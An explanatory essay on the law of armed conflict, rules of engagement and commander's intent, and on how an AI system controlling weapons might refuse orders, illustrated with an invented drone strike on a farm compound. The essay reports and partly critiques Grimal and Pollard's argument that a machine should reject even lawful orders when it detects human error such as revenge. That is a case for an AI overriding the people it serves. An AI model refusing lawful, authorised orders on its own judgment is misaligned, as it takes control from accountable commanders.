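# Rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict and AI systems that can refuse orders

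## The law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent

Soldiers at war have to meet several standards at once. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, limits how states and armed groups fight. Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives in which a competent authority specifies when, where and how troops may use force on a given mission. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation.

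Armed forces are now bringing AI systems into operations governed by the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Grimal and Pollard (2021) argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that such a system should be able to refuse a human order. To do so, it needs a standard to judge the order against. These three are the obvious candidates, and they differ in who writes them, who can change them and what happens to a person who fails to follow them.

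### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and from custom, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as binding. It applies to individuals as well as states. Three of its duties matter most in deciding whether to attack.

The principle of distinction requires a force to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target while doing so.

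Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attacker may go ahead knowing that civilians will probably die, provided the expected harm is not excessive. The rule sets no numerical limit, and competent lawyers can disagree about how much harm is excessive.

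Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. National manuals word this duty differently. As Grimal and Pollard show, a US Navy handbook calls for "reasonable" precautions, while the German manual requires every responsible leader to verify the military nature of an objective before engaging it. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty, so its forces follow the customary version. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense updated its law of war manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

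Together these duties form a legal floor, the minimum restraint the law requires regardless of the mission's rules. Allies do not all set it at exactly the same level, but no commander on any side has the power to lower it.

### Rules of engagement

Political and military authorities can add restrictions beyond those in the law, and can later remove them. They do this mainly through rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's 2020 handbook of operational law, reproduces the official US definition of them as directives that set out the circumstances and limitations under which US forces will start or continue combat with other forces. Rules of engagement do not assign missions, so permission to strike a target is not an order to strike it. Troops get their tasks from an operations order, and the rules of engagement set how much force they may use in carrying them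 out.

The US chapter sorts the purposes of these rules into political, military and legal ones. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to stop a conflict from escalating. A commander may withhold a weapon to avoid provoking a potential opponent into firing first in perceived self-defence, or may limit a unit on a training deployment to self-defence so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a combat mission. The legal purpose is to keep commanders within domestic and international law, sometimes by restating a legal rule, such as the ban on destroying religious or cultural property.

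A single set of rules of engagement can contain a sentence that restates a treaty next to one that a minister added for diplomatic reasons. Both look like rules to the soldier who reads them, but the people who issued the document can change only the second.

Rules of engagement can narrow what the law allows but never widen it. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a guide written for use by any country's forces, gives the example of a state that caps civilian harm below the level the law would accept. A state may do this because the law sets a minimum of restraint. The rules cannot permit more than the law does, because the authority that issues them did not make the law and cannot waive it. According to the handbook, policy direction gives no legal basis for using force outside the law. Similarly, a commander may tighten the rules received from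 above but may not authorise anyone to exceed them.

A rule of engagement that grants a permission only removes a restriction that policy had imposed. This week's rules can allow a munition that last week's rules banned, but they cannot allow one that the law itself prohibits.

Rules of engagement only partly govern self-defence. *AJP-3*, NATO's joint operations manual, states that alliance rules of engagement do not limit the inherent right of individuals and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack. US commanders likewise always keep the right and obligation to defend their units, although they may restrict how individual members defend themselves. Some other countries also let higher authority limit unit self-defence. In self-defence, "proportionality" means limiting the nature, duration and scope of force to what the threat requires, whereas in the law of attack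 it means weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

According to Cole and colleagues, rules of engagement have the status of guidance in some states and are lawful commands in others. This difference matters in practice when someone breaks a rule. *AJP-3* covers both by calling NATO's rules "guidance and directives".

### Commander's intent

Orders go out of date quickly, for example when a bridge turns out to be down or the enemy is not where the plan assumed. The commander's intent describes what the operation is for and what the situation should look like at the end, in a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. If the plan no longer fits, a subordinate who has lost contact with headquarters can use the intent to choose another way to achieve the same purpose.

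Strong winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943, far from their drop zones. They were meant to form a buffer ahead of the beach landings. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked any German and Italian positions they found, without waiting to regroup. The detailed plan had failed, but its purpose was still clear enough for them to act on.

Modern doctrine calls this way of working mission command, which *AJP-3* sums up as centralised intent and decentralised execution. A subordinate may depart from the plan to serve the intent, but may not break the law or ignore the rules of engagement. Intent is also the hardest of the three standards to check. A rule may forbid a named weapon in a named area, but if the commander's intent is a calm town by Friday, judging whether a particular action helps requires a prediction.

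### The duty to obey and the duty to disobey

Military law treats obedience as the default. In the United Kingdom, a service member who intentionally or recklessly disobeys a lawful command faces up to ten years in prison. Italian law punishes disobedience with up to a year of military imprisonment, or up to five years if it happens in grave danger. US service members must presume an order is lawful if it relates to military duty and comes from the proper authority.

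The presumption does not apply when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding. A soldier must disobey such an order. Grimal and Pollard treat this as a duty under customary law, binding everywhere. The best-known statement of the test comes from the court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed civilians, including women and children, in the Vietnamese village of My Lai on 16 March 1968. Calley said in his defence that a captain had ordered the killings. The judge told the jury that even if it was not sure Calley knew the order was unlawful, it had to ask whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

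The duty to refuse covers only obviously unlawful orders because most soldiers are not lawyers, and an army could not function if its members ran a legal review of every instruction. This leaves a wide grey zone. 6abc's *Can military members refuse orders?*, a news explainer that draws on US military law experts, describes the orders that soldiers must refuse as a small subset that would amount to war crimes. Most doubtful orders fall outside that subset. A soldier may refuse them, but risks a court later finding that the order was lawful.

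*Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026), a study by an Italian military prosecutor, describes Italy's legal procedure for some orders of doubtful lawfulness. A soldier who thinks an order breaks the regulations must tell the superior why, and must carry it out if the superior confirms it. Having objected, the soldier is exempt from liability if the order turns out to be unlawful. The soldier must refuse a manifestly criminal order even if it is confirmed, and must report it as soon as possible. If an order is criminal but not obviously so, liability depends largely on whether the soldier realised it was criminal.

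Countries also set different limits on the duty to obey. Under German doctrine, a soldier need not obey an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service, a far wider exception than the British or American one. Grimal and Pollard compare two officers who objected to the Iraq war. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy with the US Army in 2006, failed to persuade a court that the war's illegality excused the refusal, and left the service with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major had refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the same war, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted the major in 2005 on grounds of freedom of conscience. An AI system designed to refuse orders under one country's doctrine would therefore behave differently from one designed under an ally's.

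The duty to refuse illegal orders is also firmer in some US sources than in others. *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020), a memorandum by the US Defense Department's top lawyer, requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Yet an article in Lawfare points out that US military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order and no separate criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. A soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order is instead tried for the act itself and cannot use having followed orders as a defence. The subject is also politically contentious. In November 2025, as POGO's *Refusing Unlawful Orders* recounts, President Trump accused members of Congress of sedition after they made a video about service members' refusal of unlawful orders.

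### What happens when a soldier falls short

A serious breach of the law of armed conflict can be a war crime, for which individuals are criminally responsible. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, superior orders excuse a person only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

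A soldier who breaks a rule of engagement but stays within the law of armed conflict has committed no war crime and harmed no legally protected interest of the enemy or of civilians. If the rules are lawful commands, the breach is disobedience, and the soldier's own military can prosecute it. If they are guidance, a breach may have no consequence beyond an interview, unless another order made the rule binding.

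Under a 2016 Italian statute that Sergio quotes, personnel on international missions cannot be punished for using force in accordance with directives, the rules of engagement or lawful orders. If they negligently exceed those limits, they can be liable for a negligent offence. Neither provision applies to war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide, so following the rules of engagement does not protect a soldier from those charges.

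Failing to achieve the commander's intent is usually not an offence. If the intent was to keep a town's goodwill, a lieutenant who obeys every rule and still loses it has failed at the job. The commander may reprimand the lieutenant or give the next task to someone else, but where doctrine requires subordinates to use initiative, commanders have to tolerate honest errors of judgement.

In daily practice soldiers rely on the middle layer, the rules of engagement. Ney advises them to follow these rules because they have been reviewed for consistency with the law of war. This is sensible advice for a person under fire. An action within properly reviewed rules is very likely lawful, although an action outside them may be lawful too.

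### What refusal can mean for a machine

A court-martial cannot try software, so the people who built, approved and used it bear the consequences of a wrong refusal or a wrong strike. How the system refuses is a design choice. In the simplest design, it declines to carry out the order. It may also warn the operator and ask for confirmation, which resembles the Italian procedure of objecting first and obeying if the superior insists. A stricter design blocks the operator from giving the same order again. The system can also hold the action and refer the decision to someone with authority to approve it.

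Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has mistakenly pitched it too high. People generally regard this as a safety feature, not as mutiny. Their article also records that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019, which weakens the analogy. The analogy is also weak because an anti-stall system responds to an angle that a sensor can measure, while no sensor can measure whether civilian harm is excessive.

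They would also have the machine reject a lawful order if it detected human error behind it, such as a wish for revenge. They assume future machines whose decision-making is good enough for them to count, on the face of it, as conscious. But a much simpler program can refuse an order, for example by checking coordinates against a list of hospitals.

### The farm compound

An invented case shows how the three standards apply to one target. A force is fighting an armed group near a village, and an AI system controls one of the force's armed drones. In the afternoon, a captain orders the system to strike one of the group's mortar crews in a farm compound. The crew has been shelling the road past the village but is not firing when the order arrives, and nobody is invoking self-defence. A family lives in the compound, and the force expects the strike to kill two civilians.

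The force's lawyers consider the strike lawful. The force has verified that the crew is a military target, and no available weapon or tactic would stop the crew with less harm to the family. The lawyers judge that two expected deaths are not excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the shelling.

The mission's rules of engagement set a casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. Here the cut-off is zero, so any strike expected to kill a civilian needs a general's approval, which no one has yet requested. The commander's intent, which every unit received with the operation order, is to have the road open by dusk without turning the village against the force.

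## How rules of engagement are drafted and approved

A small group of staff officers, working from a government's instructions, probably wrote the zero cut-off that stops the captain from striking the mortar crew in the farm compound. Several headquarters would then have added to the draft before any soldier or drone operator received a version of it.

### From political guidance to a draft

A government tells its commanders what an operation should achieve and how far they may go. Some of this guidance may describe policy aims in plain narrative, so that commanders can respond sensibly as the situation changes. Drafters must turn those aims into specific permissions and limits in the rules of engagement.

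Cole and colleagues recommend giving a planning cell the job of drafting the rules of engagement. Operations staff lead the cell, working with lawyers, policy advisers and specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyber operations. American practice is similar. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the US Army chapter, operations staff run the cell, a military lawyer is their "principal assistant", and the commander is responsible for the result. Weapons experts and civil affairs personnel, who deal with the local population, also often join, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* (2025).

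The lawyers have to work out early whether the force is entering an armed conflict. If it is, the rules can permit attacks on the enemy. Otherwise, some countries allow deadly force only in self-defence.

Drafters rarely write rules of engagement from scratch. Guy Phillips, a Canadian officer, describes the origins of the American method in his 1993 thesis, *Rules of Engagement*. He quotes an expert who said the US rules of 1979 were in a state of disorganisation "only slightly short of anarchy". Admiral Thomas Hayward, then head of the US Navy, standardised them, and the new version included a list of extra measures a commander could choose from.

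The Sanremo Handbook contains a similar menu, called a compendium. Its numbered series cover subjects from individual self-defence (Series 10) to the destruction of satellites (Series 141), and the options within a series often run from a ban to a broad permission. Every set of rules must include a choice from five series: individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protection of others, warnings, and the carrying of weapons. Drafters must choose an option even if they want to prohibit the activity, so that the rules leave no doubt. In an armed conflict they must also cover attacks on military objectives and dealings with neutrals. They can use spare numbers for anything the menu lacks. The cell then checks whether the force could carry out the mission's tasks under the draft rules.

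The US Naval War College has since published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, another guide to developing national and multinational rules for training, exercises, war games and operations.

### Filling in one measure

Many rules in the Sanremo compendium contain the word SPECIFY, where the drafter has to insert a place, a weapon, a nationality or some other detail. That detail can matter a lot, as in Series 31, which covers identifying targets.

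Rule 31A requires visual identification. A note extends this to image magnifiers such as binoculars, telescopes and periscopes, but does not mention cameras. Rules 31B and 31C list thermal imaging and electro-optical sensors separately from visual means, so a drone's camera may not satisfy 31A. If the drafters in the farm compound case chose 31A, the drone might be unable to attack anything a person had not also seen directly.

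They could choose 31C instead, which has a blank for the number or combination of means of identification required from a list of thirteen. If they fill the blank with "any two", the drone could attack based on an intercepted signal and a position sent over a data link, without any image of the mortar. A more careful drafter might write, "Identification of a target must be by electro-optical means and either thermal imaging or data link information." The drone would then need a camera image, plus either a thermal image of the barrel or a position from a friendly radar that has tracked the shells.

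Both versions are proper uses of the rule, but neither guarantees compliance with the law. A warm drainpipe might meet the stricter version, so the duty of precaution would still call for other checks.

### Approval and retained rules

National authorities approve the finished rules. In a joint operation, the governing body of an organisation such as the UN or NATO may approve them instead, with its members' agreement. In NATO, this is the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat and decisions need consensus.

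NATO's drafters work from MC 362/1. Boddens Hosang (2021), a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry, quotes its definition of rules of engagement in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations*. The definition covers the use of force and also "actions which might be construed as provocative". NATO's rules can therefore govern a ship that sails close to a potential enemy without firing, whereas the official US definition refers only to combat. Like the Sanremo Handbook, the NATO compendium offers sample rules with blanks, which it marks DESIG where the Handbook uses SPECIFY. The rules for a real operation are usually as secret as the operation plan, so outsiders can learn about the sample rules but seldom see which ones were chosen.

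Some approved rules need further approval before troops may use them. Under the Sanremo system, a named commander must specifically approve the use of a retained rule, either for a single case or for a set period, area or mission. Cole and colleagues include a sample order for a naval force enforcing UN sanctions. The force's ships may fire warning shots without further approval. They need approval from the operation's commander to disable a suspect vessel by gunfire, and from the commander of the whole multinational force to board one without its master's cooperation.

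The casualty cut-off at the farm compound could be written as two rules. The first would permit attacks on the armed group within the district, except where the attacker expects to kill a civilian. The second, added under a spare number, would permit attacks despite expected civilian deaths, but only the general could authorize its use. The captain would then have a document containing the permission needed for the strike, but could not use it until the general approved. A system that answered the captain's order with "forbidden" would therefore be misleading, and referring the order to the general would fit the rules better.

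### The American standing rules

US forces have a permanent set of rules to build on, the Standing Rules of Engagement, which first appeared in 1994. The current version dates from June 2005 and is part of instruction CJCSI 3121.01B, much of which is secret. The defense secretary approves the rules, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. They apply to all US military operations abroad and to the air and sea defense of US territory.

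In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an assembly of generals and admirals that US forces do not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". But no replacement for the existing instruction on rules of engagement had appeared by early 2026, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), a news explainer from March, describes it as the baseline that commanders adapt to each mission.

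Supplemental measures adapt the rules of engagement and fall into three groups according to who can approve them. Some need approval from the president or the defense secretary. Others need approval from a combatant commander, such as the four-star officer responsible for operations in the Middle East. Measures at these two levels mostly permit a weapon, tactic or operation that is otherwise off limits. The remaining measures are all restrictions, which lower-level commanders can issue themselves unless a superior has withheld that power.

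The measures are numbered, but the public extracts of the instruction are inconsistent about which numbers need higher approval. One passage lists measures 100 to 199 among the limits that commanders can set, and another lists them among the measures that need higher approval. A program that worked out the approval level from the number would give different answers depending on which passage it was based on.

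Each headquarters adds its own measures to the rules before passing them down. A combatant commander supplements the rules approved in Washington and sends them to the commander of a joint task force, who does the same for the units below. In an example from the US Army chapter, a task force commander receives rules that do not restrict unobserved indirect fire, meaning artillery or similar fire at a target that nobody on the firing side can see. The commander wants a restriction, so must add one to the task force's own rules.

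Just Security cites Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine levels below the standing rules at which commanders may amplify them. The rules at each level must fit within those of the level above. Commanders who restrict rules that the defense secretary approved must notify the secretary, who can then see when the combined restrictions added at lower levels are making a mission harder than intended.

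### When no rule covers the case

In the artillery example, the rules that reached the task force contained nothing about unobserved indirect fire, so its units could use such fire until their commander added a restriction. Under the Sanremo Handbook, forces with the same rules could not use unobserved indirect fire until a further rule authorised it.

Cole and colleagues apply this default generally. If the rules do not address an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it except in individual or unit self-defence. As exceptions, ships and aircraft keep their ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight, and forces may use direct fire and observed indirect fire unless a rule restricts them.

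The US standing rules of engagement let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic available to accomplish the mission, unless a measure restricts it or it needs approval from the defense secretary or a combatant commander. The same instruction contains separate rules for the use of force, which cover tasks such as helping civil authorities on US territory. Under those rules, troops instead need the defense secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic not already on the approved list.

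In programming terms, the Sanremo default is an allow-list and the American one is roughly a deny-list. Suppose the drone over the farm compound carries a jammer that could cut the mortar crew off from its spotter. Jamming might protect the road without killing anyone, but no rule mentions it. A system following the Sanremo default would have to ask a commander before jamming, even though jamming seems less harmful than the strike. Under the American default, the system could jam if doing so was lawful in the circumstances and no higher authority had reserved the decision.

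Software needs more information to follow the American default. It has to assess whether an unlisted action is lawful, which is hard even for lawyers, and it needs an up-to-date list of everything that higher commanders have restricted or reserved. Missing data is also more dangerous, because a system that fails to load part of a deny-list will do things it should refuse, and the operator may not notice until a weapon has detonated. If part of an allow-list fails to load, the system refuses things it should do, which the operator will probably notice quickly. Wrongful refusals can also lead to deaths, for example if a patrol is waiting for fire support, but they leave time for a person to step in.

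This is a reason to give a refusing system an allow-list even in an American force. The drawback is that the system would refer many actions that its commander could take without asking anyone. The designers have to store whichever default they choose alongside the rules, because the same text permits different things under each default.

### Allies with different rules

Countries that fight together often cannot agree on a single set of rules. They have signed different treaties, interpret shared ones differently and have their own domestic laws and policies. A government may therefore add restrictions, commonly known as national caveats, for its own troops. Cole and colleagues advise partners to negotiate over their differences instead of settling for the lowest common denominator. Where they cannot agree, they should at least tell one another what their forces may not do.

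A matrix is one way to share this information. In the handbook's example, which covers four imaginary countries enforcing an embargo at sea, "ask first" means the unit needs permission from higher authority.

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend other nations' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask first |
| Fire warning shots | Ask first | Yes | No | Yes |
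| Fire to disable a ship | Ask first | No | No | Yes |
| Search and detain people | Ask first | No | No | Ask first |
| Board a ship that cooperates | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship that does not cooperate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Board a ship that resists | No | No | No | Only if the threat of resistance is low |

A commander who wants to board a suspected smuggler has to send a ship from Nation D. If all four navies bought the same AI system and loaded their own rules, C's ships would refuse an order to fire warning shots, A's would refer it, and the other two navies' ships would comply. All of the systems would be working correctly, but a commander without the matrix might mistake C's refusal for a fault.

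Troops can also answer to two authorities at once. Phillips describes Canadian fighter pilots who joined American patrols over the Persian Gulf before and during the 1991 war. Canada's government controlled the use of its aircraft, while American commanders directed daily flying. The pilots' rules had to account for both authorities and make clear when the pilots could fire to protect themselves or others without fear of starting the war.

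US forces under a multinational commander follow the multinational rules for the mission if the defense secretary has ordered them to. If those rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defense, US troops follow their own rules while their chain of command resolves the conflict.

### What drafters leave out

The US Army chapter tells drafters not to restate the law of armed conflict. They may stress a point that matters on a particular operation, as the 1991 Gulf War rules did with cultural property, but should not include long discussions of the Geneva Conventions. Troops have to remember the rules under stress, and a page of treaty law would make the few instructions specific to the mission harder to recall.

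As a result, the written rules are deliberately incomplete. Boddens Hosang notes that necessity and proportionality do not normally appear in the text, although they apply to every use of force in the operation. A trained soldier applies them from memory. A program given only the rules of engagement might have permission to attack the mortar crew but no test for excessive civilian harm, so its designers would have to add the law separately.

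Drafters are also supposed to leave out tactics, such as the lines and checkpoints that coordinate an advance, because these belong elsewhere in the operations order and including them in the rules would limit the commander's flexibility. A rule may forbid unobserved artillery fire, but it should not explain how observers contact the gunners or how the gunners aim. Phillips uses a naval term, "rudder orders", for rules that go too far and tell a commander how to fight the unit. For example, the highest levels of the US government set the targets, weapons and timing for the American air strike on Syrian anti-aircraft sites in Lebanon on 4 December 1983. Phillips counts this as undue political involvement because it prevented the commander from deciding how best to use the available forces.

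### The soldier's card

Most soldiers never see the full rules, which in the US Army form a classified appendix to the operations order at levels above a brigade. They get a pocket card, an unclassified summary written in short sentences with one idea in each. It typically tells them which forces have been declared hostile, which people and property they may protect with deadly force, and when and how to detain someone. Nobody has time to read the card in a crisis, so it mainly helps with training and memory.

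The front of the model card for armed conflict by Cole and colleagues has blanks for the mission, the area and the targets that soldiers may attack there. It also has instructions to shout a warning before firing in self-defence if there is time, to fire only aimed shots and to use no more force than needed to stop the threat. The back is a code of conduct that stays the same for every mission. Under it, soldiers must not attack people who surrender, and must treat detainees humanely, care for the wounded and respect civilians and their property.

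The card would be a poor source of rules for a machine. Boddens Hosang points out that it differs from the actual rules of engagement, and the simplification that helps a frightened 19-year-old could leave out conditions that software needs. The full rules are a better starting point, but drafters wrote them for people who already know the law and can ask what an order means. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic approach works for autonomous weapons for now. Eventually, though, drafters may have to write rules for specific weapons as well as for the people who operate them.

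## How rules of engagement change during an operation

The captain who wants to strike the mortar crew in the farm compound can ask the general to approve this strike, which would leave the rules as they are. The captain can also ask for a change to the rules, such as raising the casualty cut-off from zero to two for the rest of the operation. A change would affect every unit under those rules, so it goes through a formal procedure that may take longer than the captain has before dusk. Authorities can change the rules quickly when they want to, as Israel's military did in October 2023 when it raised the number of civilian deaths its officers could risk.

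### Request, authorisation and implementation

Cole and colleagues describe a procedure that uses three formatted messages. Any commander in the operational chain can send a request (ROEREQ) to add, modify or cancel a rule, and must explain why the force needs the change and what will happen without it. A higher headquarters approves or refuses the request in an authorisation message (ROEAUTH). The commander who receives the answer then sends an implementation message (ROEIMP) to the units below. That commander may add restrictions or withhold a newly authorised rule, so soldiers may still not be allowed to use a rule weeks after it was authorised.

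All three messages have the same five paragraphs, which cover the reasons, the new rules, the cancelled rules, the earlier rules still in force and any remarks. Staff write out each rule in full, so a commander should need only the latest message to know every rule that applies.

In the handbook's worked example, the naval force from its sample order is enforcing the sanctions against an imaginary country, Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo are harassing the naval force, and smugglers are using Bravo's territorial sea. Its commander requests rule 20D, which permits force against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and rule 50F, which permits entry into Bravo's waters. The commander's superior grants 20D but refuses 50F because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action.

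The sample messages contain mistakes that busy staff could easily make. The first paragraph of the authorisation names 20C as the rule granted, but the second grants 20D. Rule 20C was already in force, so a program that read only the first paragraph would register no change. The implementation message has the same label in its subject line as the authorisation, "ROEAUTH Serial One", and software that filed messages by subject might discard it as a duplicate. The remarks also quote the refused rule in full, including the words "is permitted", before adding that it is not authorised, so a program that searched the text for permissions could send a ship into Bravo's waters. A staff officer would probably spot all these problems in a minute.

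### Who can tighten or loosen a rule

Commanders can usually tighten a rule on their own authority, although US commanders who restrict the defense secretary's rules must report it as soon as practicable. To loosen a rule, they need approval from whoever imposed the restriction or from a higher commander or official. For example, if a task force commander bans unobserved artillery fire, a battalion commander in that task force cannot lift the ban without that approval.

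A US request to change the rules goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone who can approve it. According to *Rules of Engagement*, intermediate commands may disapprove a request, so the defense secretary may never see one that only the secretary could grant. Lawyers at a higher headquarters may also decide that the request is unnecessary because the existing rules already authorize the action.

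The US Army chapter advises lawyers to be especially careful with requests that need presidential or secretarial approval, since officials have already thought hard about those measures. A request is more likely to be approved if the original planners could not have foreseen the unit's mission. The captain at the farm compound would struggle to make that argument, because armed groups often operate near families and the general presumably knew that when setting the cut-off.

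A system that refuses an order could at least tell the captain which commander to ask, but it could not predict whether the headquarters in between would forward the request.

### Keeping track of the current version

Staff number each message that changes the rules, so a unit that receives serial six after serial four knows it has missed one. But a unit that has received serials one to five cannot tell from the numbering that it has missed serial six until a later message arrives. An AI system that loses its data link has the same problem, because its copy of the rules can be out of date without any gap in the numbering.

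The rules may change often in the first days of an operation, which makes those days the hardest. The US Army chapter tells military lawyers to arrange for the operations centre to show them each new message immediately, and to check the message traffic periodically for any they missed. Staff also have to catalogue requests and approvals and ensure that the whole force uses only the latest serial. US command websites hold superseded and cancelled rules as well as current ones. Lawyers can use the old rules as examples, but software that loads everything it finds could apply rules that are no longer in force.

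Soldiers' pocket cards need their own system for handling changes to the rules. One method is to print each new version on card of a different colour, then collect and destroy the old cards, but a soldier who missed the last briefing may not know which colour is current. Another is to put an "as of" date on every card, but the date doesn't show whether the card is still correct. The US chapter recommends putting the rules for every phase of an operation on one card if planners already know them. This avoids reprinting, but the soldier has to know which phase has begun.

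Troops also receive some permissions before any document arrives. In the system Cole and colleagues describe, a commander can approve the use of a retained rule by the quickest appropriate means and confirm it formally later. The general could approve the strike on the mortar crew by radio at four o'clock, with written confirmation arriving at five. An AI system that required the document would refuse a properly approved strike for an hour, while one that accepted the radio call would have to verify the speaker's identity.

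### The 2009 tactical directive in Afghanistan

A list of the numbered rules may not include every restriction on troops, because commanders also issue tactical directives, which limit how troops conduct certain missions or use certain weapons. The best-documented examples come from the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Its commander revised one directive in September 2008, and NATO presented a recently issued one to journalists in January 2009 (NATO, 2009).

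In May 2009, air support for troops fighting the Taliban in Farah province killed many civilians. General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF soon afterwards and issued a directive on 2 July. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the public parts. McChrystal argued that the Taliban could not defeat the coalition militarily, but that the coalition could defeat itself by alienating the population. He called civilian harm a legal and moral issue but devoted most of the directive to how it affected the campaign.

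Under the directive, troops could use air-delivered weapons, artillery and mortars against residential compounds only in limited conditions, which remain secret. Only Afghan forces were to enter Afghan houses. ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence. Commanders could still use force to protect their troops if they had no other effective option.

*Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) gives an example of how the directive could work in practice. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, the coalition unit could break contact and wait them out instead of calling in aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the goal as reserving close air support for forces in imminent danger of being overrun.

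The directive combined firm prohibitions with a request for judgement. Some of it would be easy to put into software, since a program can store the locations of mosques. But McChrystal also told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air support near homes, with no publicly stated threshold. He wrote that he expected troops to follow his intent because he could not prescribe the right amount of force for every situation.

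The directive also changed less for some allies than for others. According to AINonline's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009), senior British air force officers said it brought ISAF into line with procedures their own crews already followed. An AI system loaded with the British rules might have needed little updating.

*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) lists other documents that applied at the same time: new counterinsurgency guidance, a revised procedure for escalating force and a directive on driving. In March 2010 McChrystal added a directive on night raids, which ISAF (2010) announced. A unit planning to enter a compound after dark had to satisfy the rules of engagement and both tactical directives.

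Sources give different dates for the main 2009 directive. The public text is dated 2 July, ISAF later gave the date as 1 July, and AINonline called it the directive of 6 July. Software that identified documents by date could count this one directive as three.

### The 2010 revision

Many soldiers thought the 2009 restrictions put them in danger, and senators raised the issue in June 2010 at the confirmation hearing for General David Petraeus, the nominee to succeed McChrystal. In a 2016 article that the ICRC case reprints, Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, a former US Army officer, write that Petraeus found the directives generally sound, but that some subordinate commanders had added restrictions of their own. He also found that troops were losing opportunities to attack the enemy and sometimes could not do everything necessary to protect themselves.

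Petraeus issued a revised directive on 1 August 2010, and its public text (ISAF, 2010) barred subordinate commanders from restricting the guidance further without his approval. Usually, any commander may tighten a rule. Under this directive, an AI system that accepted tighter rules from any officer would have helped a battalion commander in Afghanistan disobey Petraeus. Designers might build a system this way because they assume that accepting a tighter rule is always safe. Few people would have noticed the disobedience, because it would have resulted in strikes that did not happen.

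The revision also required the approving commander to determine that no civilians were present before using air-delivered weapons or indirect fire. If the commander could not assess the risk, such fire was prohibited except in two situations involving danger to ISAF or Afghan forces, the details of which are secret. A building that looked uninhabitable, or that an earlier strike had hit, was not exempt. The force's lawyers consider the farm compound strike lawful, but it would fail this test unless one of the secret exceptions applied.

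The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reported that the directive could make air strikes easier, while Time (2010) described it as adding restrictions. Both readings were reasonable, because a unit whose commander had imposed extra limits could now regain some freedom, while a unit that had followed the 2009 directive as written might have faced a stricter test. The extra limits were in local orders, so a comparison of the two directives alone would miss this difference.

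The next commander, General John Allen, issued another revision in November 2011. It replaced a Petraeus version of 7 July 2011 (ISAF, 2011), so the rules had already been revised at least once since August 2010. Allen's directive required troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian and every compound a civilian structure until otherwise apparent, and that civilians were present wherever there was evidence of habitation. A presumption like this determines what software should assume when its sensor data are insufficient.

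In February 2013, after a NATO air strike requested by Afghan forces killed 10 civilians in Kunar province, President Hamid Karzai banned those forces from requesting air support in residential areas. ISAF's commander supported the ban. It applied to the forces requesting strikes, so a system that checked only the rules for the aircraft could easily miss it.

### Measuring the effect of the directives

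International forces reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, about 39 percent of all civilian deaths in the war that year. The Associated Press (2010) reported that civilian deaths attributed to NATO forces fell after McChrystal's directive. According to Petraeus and Kolenda, from 2010 to 2012 civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent and US losses in ground engagements fell by 22 percent.

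These figures are evidence against the fear that protecting civilians would inevitably lead to more soldiers' deaths, but they are weak evidence that the directives caused the improvement. Petraeus was defending a policy he had helped run, and the 2010 to 2012 comparison starts after the first directive was in force. Thousands of extra US troops were in Afghanistan for much of that period.

UN figures in the ICRC case show that civilian casualties from Western air operations fell by 42 percent between 2011 and 2012. Air operations still killed 126 civilians in 2012, including 51 children. The UN linked that year's overall fall in civilian deaths to less ground fighting, fewer air strikes and fewer suicide attacks. Stricter rules could have reduced the number of strikes, but so could the decline in fighting, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

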